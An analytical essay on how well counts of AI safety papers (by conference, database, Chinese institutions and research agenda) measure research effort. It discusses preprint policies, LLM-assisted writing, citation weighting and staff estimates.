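Scholarly databases don't solve these problems. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, one of the sources ETO uses, so they collected Anthropic's research from its website. OpenAlex covers most of arXiv, where Anthropic posts some of its papers, so it may include those papers without recording where the authors work. In that case, a count of all safety papers would include them even though a count by company would miss them.

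The study's data lacked OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it could have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations in the study by nearly three quarters.

### What conference and database counts leave out

Leaving out a type of publication lowers the count of safety papers, but it changes safety's share of AI research only if safety researchers publish that way more or less often than other AI researchers do.

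| Work left out | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | An arXiv search found 3,813 safety papers in 2025, against 1,282 at ten conferences | Conference counts understate output and lag behind it; ETO includes preprints |
| Workshop papers | An early result that a team presents before running the full experiments | Main-track counts understate new topics |
| Forum posts | Mathematical theory on the Alignment Forum | Both kinds of count understate agent foundations |
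| System cards | OpenAI's account of the tests it ran on its o1 model | Conference counts understate evaluations of dangerous capabilities |
| Government evaluations | A Chinese state think tank's security tests of coding models | Both kinds of count understate evaluations and the role of governments |
| Work in Chinese | An article in a domestic journal with no English title or abstract | Both kinds of count understate China's output; the effect on safety's share is unclear |
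| Hazardous results | A reliable way around a model's safeguards | Both kinds of count understate research on attacks and misuse |
| Commercially valuable results | A training method that makes a model both safer and more capable | Both kinds of count understate company research, though safety's share may look too high |

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Some system cards do reach the databases. OpenAI posted its o1 system card on arXiv, for example, so ETO's corpus could include it as an ordinary article. But a card can report many experiments, and a paper count would give it the same weight as a paper that reports one experiment.

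The arXiv and conference totals for 2025 overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

### Safety research in China

Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, keeps a database of frontier AI safety papers with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Its *2024 in Review* (2025) reports that Chinese institutions published about seven such papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024.

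That is roughly 200 papers a year. ETO, which uses a much broader definition, counts an average of about 1,100 safety articles a year with a Chinese affiliation between 2019 and 2024. Concordia AI includes only research on large models and on AI for science. It acknowledged in an earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), that this leaves out many relevant papers on smaller models.

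Alignment and robustness were the main topics in both 2023 and 2024. Interpretability was a small part of the total, although its share grew in 2024. Interpretability leads in the conference counts, but some of this difference comes from the selection rule. Researchers often study interpretability in small models, which Concordia AI excludes and Silva and Oduro include.

Output was steady during 2024, and Concordia AI suggests that interest may have levelled off after rising in the wake of ChatGPT. But the number of leading research groups rose from 11 in May to 24 in December, which Concordia AI reads as a sign that more researchers were making safety their main focus.

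Part of that increase may be automatic. A group qualifies if one of its senior researchers has guided at least three papers in the database. If older papers continue to count, a group that publishes two papers a year will qualify in its second year without publishing more each year. Concordia AI's counts end in December 2024, and its *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a newer edition of the main report in July 2026.

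State-backed institutions do much of China's AI safety research. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database, while independent safety organisations have almost no money. The lab also develops general-purpose models. Few Chinese institutions would therefore appear on a list of dedicated safety organisations, so growth in Chinese research could explain some of the fall in the tracker's linked share.

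Some state-backed work appears only in long reports, which would not appear in a count of conference papers. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes two of them. One is a 58-page report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, and includes its first full results from security tests of coding models. The other, described in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, is a 90-page report on AI agents from TC260, a standards body.

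None of these figures show how much safety research appears only in Chinese. Concordia AI selects papers by who wrote them, not by language, and ETO leaves out articles with no English title or abstract. Searching Chinese journals for the usual Chinese term for AI safety would also return work on AI security, such as protecting a model's files from theft, because the term covers both.

### Research that nobody publishes

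Delaney and colleagues give several reasons a company might not publish safety research. Attackers could learn how to defeat a safeguard, competitors could copy a method that also improves performance, and foreign governments could benefit. Researchers also sometimes don't want to write a paper.

These reasons affect some topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively safe to publish, but think some robustness research is better kept private. The published record may therefore overstate interpretability's share of company research and understate the share devoted to attacks and defences.

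Some evidence suggests that companies have become more cautious about publishing. Strauss and colleagues found that publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had slowed its releases to keep a competitive edge, and add that it had taken on more product work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at DeepMind said it was harder for them to get permission to publish.

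The fall in publications is weak evidence of secrecy by itself. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also show notable declines, and universities have much less commercial reason to withhold results. The main machine-learning conferences accepted about a third more papers in 2024 than in 2023, so the database was probably missing some recent work. DeepMind's steeper fall still needs an explanation, and the newspaper report offers a plausible one.

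A Fudan University commentary on Stanford HAI's 2026 index reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, as major developers disclosed less about training data and model size. Companies could disclose less about these subjects and still publish as much safety research as before.

Chinese developers publish few safety results for individual models. The technology research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the report gives no comparable figure for American developers.

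Security findings can also disappear from public view after publication. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville describes how the Chinese developer Z.ai removed from its website a list of software vulnerabilities that one of its models had found. Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

None of these sources show how much safety research remains unpublished, and ETO says it has no way of knowing. Low counts for dangerous subjects are therefore hard to interpret. For example, only one paper in the ten-venue study is mainly about biorisk. Few people may be working on the subject, or they may be keeping their results private, and one would have to ask them to find out.

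## Can paper counts stand in for research effort?

Paper counts can show that work on a topic has grown over a few years, and sometimes which of two similar topics gets more work. They are a poor guide to how researchers divide their time among topics in general, because researchers on different topics publish at different rates and in different places.

### From researcher-years to counted papers

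Four quantities determine how many papers a count finds on a topic:

counted papers = researcher-years × papers per researcher-year × fraction published in the corpus × fraction labelled safety

A researcher-year, one person working full time for a year, is the only one of the four that measures effort. The equation leaves out papers that a classifier mislabels as safety research.

Suppose that 100 people spend a year on jailbreaks and another 100 spend it testing whether models can carry out long cyberattacks. All the numbers here are invented:

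| | Jailbreaks | Cyberattack tests |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | 100 | 100 |
| Papers per researcher-year | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Fraction published in the corpus | 50% | 20% |
| Fraction labelled safety | 80% | 50% |
| Counted papers | 40 | 4 |

The tests take longer, many of the results go into system cards instead of papers, and some abstracts read like those of ordinary coding benchmarks. Each of these differences is at most a factor of 2.5, but together they make one topic look ten times as large as the other.

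The last three factors cancel out if they are the same on both sides of a comparison. They are roughly the same when comparing a single topic over two or three years, unless something has changed how its researchers publish. They are also roughly the same for red-teaming and adversarial robustness, where similar people run similar experiments and submit the results to the same conferences.

When two topics have less similar publishing habits, it takes a larger gap in paper counts to show a gap in research effort. If each of the three factors could be up to twice as large for one topic as for the other, their product could be up to eight times as large. Silva and Oduro's ten-venue study has 761 papers on interpretability and 113 on scalable oversight, a ratio of 6.7, so scalable oversight could have just as many researchers. The study has only 14 papers on scheming and deception, a ratio of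 54, so even an eightfold difference would leave interpretability with about seven times as many researchers. The twofold limit is a guess, though, and it is too low for topics whose researchers mostly write blog posts.

### Do language models raise output per researcher?

Comparisons over time depend on researchers publishing at a steady rate, which language models may have changed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who began drafting with language models then produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background.

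In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argue that Kusumegi and colleagues' method would produce such a result even if the models had no effect. The method dates each author's adoption to the first month in which a detector flags one of their abstracts as machine-assisted. Suppose the detector flags one paper in five at random. An author who submits one paper in a month has a 20% chance of being recorded as adopting that month, while an author who submits three has a 49% chance, so recorded adoption dates tend to land in busy months.

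The baseline is also a problem because it is the month before adoption, which by definition contains no flagged papers and so tends to have low output. In the simplest case, output in that month is 20% below the author's average, so a return to the average looks like a 25% increase.

Renault and colleagues tested this on real data by replacing the detector with a search for abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find". Authors' output seemed to rise by about 45% after the first match, compared with about 43% with a detector like the original. Renault and colleagues also ran the detector on data from before ChatGPT existed and still found a rise of about 12%. They claim only that this method can't show an effect of language models on output, not that there is none.

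Other studies also link language model use to higher output. But according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, nobody has yet established how much of the link is causal. The estimates from Kusumegi and colleagues would be hard to apply to AI safety in any case, because their analysis of output left out the core AI fields.

Contaldi (2026) used only submission counts and author lists from arXiv, without detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to the historical rate. From December 2025 to September 2026, they were 17% above that trend, with the largest jump in mathematics, at 27%. The increase followed the release of AI models that can work through long tasks with little supervision.

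The AI categories had no such jump. Submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew by 41% in the first nine months of 2025 and by 43% in the same months of 2026. In the language-processing category, growth fell from 21% to 19%. Contaldi warns that publication counts from before and after late 2025 are no longer comparable in the affected fields, but on this evidence AI research is not yet one of those fields.

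AI researchers may still be writing faster than they used to. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a 2025 study with data to September 2024, found that machine-modified text was most common in computer science and had grown fastest there. If language models raised output gradually from 2023, the increase would already be part of the steep trend that Contaldi uses as a baseline. Some of the growth in safety papers since 2022 could then reflect faster writing. This would affect safety's share of accepted papers less, because other AI researchers have the same tools.

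The mix of topics could still shift. Contaldi found the largest increases in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. In particle physics, for example, growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22% between 2025 and 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. If the same is true of safety research, agent foundations could gain papers faster than slow experiments with human participants, even if nobody changed topic. The earlier study also found more machine-modified text in crowded research areas, so language models may widen the gap between popular topics and the rest. Both effects are speculative because neither study looked at safety research separately.

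### New limits on submissions

Preprint servers' rules can change paper counts even when research effort stays the same. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month in response to an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. Authors also risk a year's suspension for posting unchecked language model output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

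The monthly limit will probably have little effect on totals. It applies to the account that submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting. Contaldi estimates that the limit could have affected at most 23.5% of mathematics papers in September 2026, the share with at least one author who appeared on three or more papers that month. By 23 October, arXiv had received 14% more papers than in the whole of October 2025.

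Another rule matters more for counts by topic. According to The Decoder, arXiv now accepts computer science review and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. Much writing on AI governance and research strategy takes one of those forms, while most work on jailbreaks and interpretability appears in ordinary research papers. The rule alone could therefore make governance shrink relative to technical work in preprint counts.

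SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away papers about AI models and theories of AI's future for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen 2026). It still considered some empirical social science on AI case by case. A monthly count of SocArXiv papers would therefore show a sharp drop in AI research because of this policy, even though researchers had not stopped doing the work.

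Reviewers reject most conference submissions, which somewhat limits how much extra papers can inflate conference counts. But acceptance rates at the main machine-learning conferences did not fall much as submissions multiplied, so many more submissions would still raise the count.

### What one paper costs

Papers on different topics take very different amounts of work. Two doctoral students might write a jailbreak paper in three months, or half a researcher-year in total, by running a new attack on a public benchmark and having another language model judge the answers.

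*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, took far more work. Its subtitle refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming", and even 2,000 hours is more than most people work in a year. Those hours were spent attacking the defence and don't include the work of building it. In a paper count, it has the same weight as the students' jailbreak.

Contaldi's study is at the low end of effort per paper. He had an AI agent collect the data, run the analysis and write the first draft. A complete draft took 3.75 hours and about 60 exchanges with the agent. He estimates that a comparable analysis would normally take at least a working week.

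Most conference papers on safety are probably closer in effort to the students' jailbreak than to *Constitutional Classifiers*, since nearly all the conference papers in Silva and Oduro's study rely on automated metrics. Topics that need human testers or months of access to an unreleased model will have fewer papers for the same effort. Researcher-years also leave out computing and outside testers, which can be a large part of an evaluation's cost.

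Researchers can also split the same work into different numbers of papers. A team that publishes one project as three short papers triples its count, and a funder who rewards paper counts would encourage such splitting.

### Dividing a paper among its authors

Fractional counting, which Strauss and colleagues used for organisations, divides the credit for a paper, while full counting gives every author credit for the whole paper. If ten people write ten papers together, each gets credit for ten papers under full counting and one under fractional counting. Estimates of effort need fractional counting because the individual totals add up to the number of papers only when credit is divided.

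The two methods are related by an equation that Contaldi uses:

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

Here "papers per author" is the full count. He applied the equation to mathematics papers on arXiv, leaving out those also listed under computer science:

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 |
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 |
| Papers per author, full counting | 1.11 | 1.27 |
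| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| Papers per author, fractional counting | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Output per author rose by 14% under full counting and by 27% under fractional counting. The fractional figure rose more because teams became smaller, so a study that used only full counting would have missed about half the increase.

Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth in papers to a larger number of authors, but one month of data can't show that more people were doing mathematics. Suppose 1,000 people each write a paper every six months on average, at random times. About 154 of them will appear as authors in a given month. If they all double their output, about 283 will appear, an increase of 84% with no new people. The number of papers per author in that month would rise only from 1.09 to 1.18. The growth in mathematics could therefore come largely from the same people publishing more often.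 Counting distinct authors over a whole year would help separate the two explanations.

Measuring the safety field by counting one conference's paper authors would have the same problem. Fractional counting assumes that all of a paper's authors did equal work. A company researcher who advised a student for an hour a week gets as much credit as the student who ran the experiments. Mentoring is common in safety research, so equal shares probably overstate mentors' effort on these papers and understate their students'.

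### Does the paper add anything?

Effort also differs from value, which some analysts try to measure with citations. In ETO's data, a small fraction of American safety articles receives most of the citations, so most papers in an unweighted count have few citations.

Weighting papers by citations would not fix the comparison between topics, because it would make large topics look even larger. Anyone who publishes a new attack or defence has to compare it with earlier ones, so a successful paper in a crowded area like jailbreaking can collect hundreds of citations. An equally good paper on a subject that 20 people study has too few researchers to cite it that often.

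Some research also looks like progress on safety when it mostly reflects progress in AI generally. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general tests of ability, and found that many of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A stronger model would therefore tend to do better on them even if nobody had worked on its safety.

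Such a benchmark may still measure something important, since people want truthful models whether or not truthfulness comes with general ability. But ordinary commercial development would probably have produced much of the improvement on it anyway, so a paper reporting that improvement counts as safety research even though the field might have lost little without it. *Safetywashing* doesn't show how many papers this affects, and many kinds of safety work, such as interpretability, often don't use these benchmarks.

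### Comparing papers with staff

Staff estimates measure effort more directly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Over the same period, the conference tracker's count of safety papers rose from 48 to 744. By these figures, papers per full-time equivalent would have risen nearly eightfold, from 0.16 to 1.24.

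Many of the papers probably come from people outside the organisations in the staff estimate, such as university researchers who occasionally publish on safety, since faster writing can't explain a change that large. The tracker links only about a third of papers from 2020 to 2025 to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

How much this explains depends on when the outsiders arrived. If the linked share was a third in both years, output per person among dedicated staff still rose nearly eightfold, perhaps because they began sending more of their work to conferences. But if dedicated staff wrote all 48 papers in 2022 and only 16% of the 2025 papers (the linked share in 2026), their output rose only from 0.16 to 0.20 papers per person. The tracker's data on individual papers should show which scenario is closer to the truth.

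The staff figures are uncertain too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its estimate on the organisations its author could find, and a commenter suggested that dozens were missing. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field's research agendas, estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, which includes the teams that train companies' models after the initial training run. It gives at least 100 each for safeguards, red-teaming and capability evaluations. Those four agendas total more than 800 people, unless some people work on more than one. Staff estimates evidently depend on what counts as safety work, just as paper counts do.

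Arb Research also lists some of each agenda's recent papers and posts, which allows a rough calculation of output per person:

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Listed outputs | Outputs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 | 0.4–4.4 |
| Sparse coding (a branch of interpretability) | 50–100 | 44 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Scheming evaluations | 30–60 | 7 | 0.1–0.2 |
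| Safeguards | 100 or more | 6 | 0.06 or less |

The learning-theoretic agenda has at least 33 times as many listed outputs per person as safeguards research. Some of that gap is probably real, because three theorists can post their ideas as they go, while many people who build safeguards work for companies that may not want to publish details attackers could use.

But these ratios don't measure productivity. The lists are selections, and Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. Its safeguards list has six items, while the tracker found 199 papers on safeguards from 2019 to 2026. The list for capability evaluations repeats two items and includes a call for grant applications. A reader commented on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the titles of all three outputs for another agenda seemed to be invented, although the links worked.

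Comparing the staff ranges with the tracker's paper counts avoids the problems with the lists. The tracker has 22 times as many papers on safeguards as on control (199 to 9). By Arb Research's estimates, safeguards could have only twice as many staff as control (100 to 50), or more than 20 times as many if control has five people. As a measure of relative staffing, the paper ratio could therefore be about right or too high by a factor of 11.

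Staff estimates better support a larger gap in the paper counts, the one between interpretability and control. Arb Research divides interpretability into 14 agendas, whose staff estimates add up to between 384 and 934 people. That is 8 to 190 times its estimate for control. The tracker lists 657 interpretability papers and 9 control papers, a ratio of 73. The interpretability staff totals are probably too high, because two of the agendas have the same estimate and list the same people, but far more people still seem to work on interpretability than on control.

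### Does a low count mean that a topic is neglected?

Control is a good test of paper counts because it seems almost absent from the conferences, with nine papers, or 0.4% of the tracker's safety papers. If the same share of the estimated 600 technical staff worked on control, that would be two or three people. Arb Research's range for the number of people working on it is about 2 to 20 times higher, and its list of those involved includes Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and three of the largest AI companies. A funder who relied on the conference count would therefore underestimate the work under way.

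A low paper count indicates low research effort only if the topic's researchers publish about as often as others do, their papers are in the corpus, and the classifier labels those papers correctly. The classifier often mislabels papers on rare threats such as biorisk.

A topic can also receive little effort without being neglected. Even 50 people would be a small part of the field, but whether that is too few depends on how likely models are to resist human control and how much this research would help if they did. Some topics deserve little work because the harm is unlikely or because nobody has a promising idea. A funder also needs to know whether capable people would take the money and whether more of them would speed up progress, and can't learn any of this from a paper count.

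High counts are more informative than low ones. A low count may reflect effort that went unpublished, but 657 papers on interpretability must have taken a lot of work, even if a fair number were mislabelled. It would be hard to argue from any existing data that researchers have overlooked interpretability as a whole, although they may still neglect particular questions within it. This reasoning will become weaker if AI agents can produce acceptable papers in a few hours.

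A low count is still a reason to look further. Someone who finds nine papers on control can, in a few days, read them and ask their authors who else works on the subject.

### Does the field need better research more than it needs researchers?

The tracker's developers recommend improving the quality and relevance of existing research instead of only adding papers and researchers, mainly because outsiders account for most of the growth.

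That growth supports part of their conclusion. If hundreds of papers appear each year without help from safety funders, paying for one more of the same kind changes little. Funders might do more with the same money by persuading some of the outside teams to work on a more important question.

But the conclusion also requires that the outsiders' papers have room to improve and that someone knows how to improve them, and the counts don't show either. The developers did not score how much each paper reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because they found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it. Papers without a link could therefore be just as good as those with one. The developers did score how central safety is to each paper, so comparing those scores between the two groups would be a first test.

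Adding researchers can also be the best way to improve relevance. The field may have plenty of people writing jailbreak papers but too few working on control, in which case a funder would want to recruit for control. The total number of safety papers doesn't show whether such gaps exist. The developers' advice is most convincing for crowded topics, and it still allows this kind of recruiting, since they object only to adding researchers as the sole aim.

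*Safetywashing* gives their view some independent support. If many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, choosing better measures could help more than publishing another hundred papers that use the old ones.

### Why count papers anyway?

Other measures of research effort also have serious problems. Arb Research's estimate for control spans a factor of ten, and its figures are hard to reconcile with the 600 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Companies rarely publish how many people work on each safety topic. Grant records leave out what companies spend, and surveys cover only the people who answer them.

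Conference papers are public, so anyone can check a count by reading the papers behind it. Another team can repeat the count with the same rules, or change one rule and see how much the result changes. Analysts can also apply today's definition of red-teaming to papers from 2019, whereas it would be difficult to find out now how many people were working on it that year. A language model can classify tens of thousands of abstracts for much less than it would cost to interview a few hundred researchers.

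Repeating a count every year with the same method is especially useful because constant errors affect the trend less than the level. If the tracker misses half of all control papers every year, its total will be too low, but it will still show when the number of control papers doubles.

A modest survey would make the counts much more informative about effort. Someone could pick 50 random papers from each of several topics and ask their authors how many months of work each paper took, counting everyone involved. Multiplying each topic's average by its number of papers would give a rough estimate of the time spent on its published work. This would still miss projects that never became papers, but it would be better than guessing how much work a paper takes.
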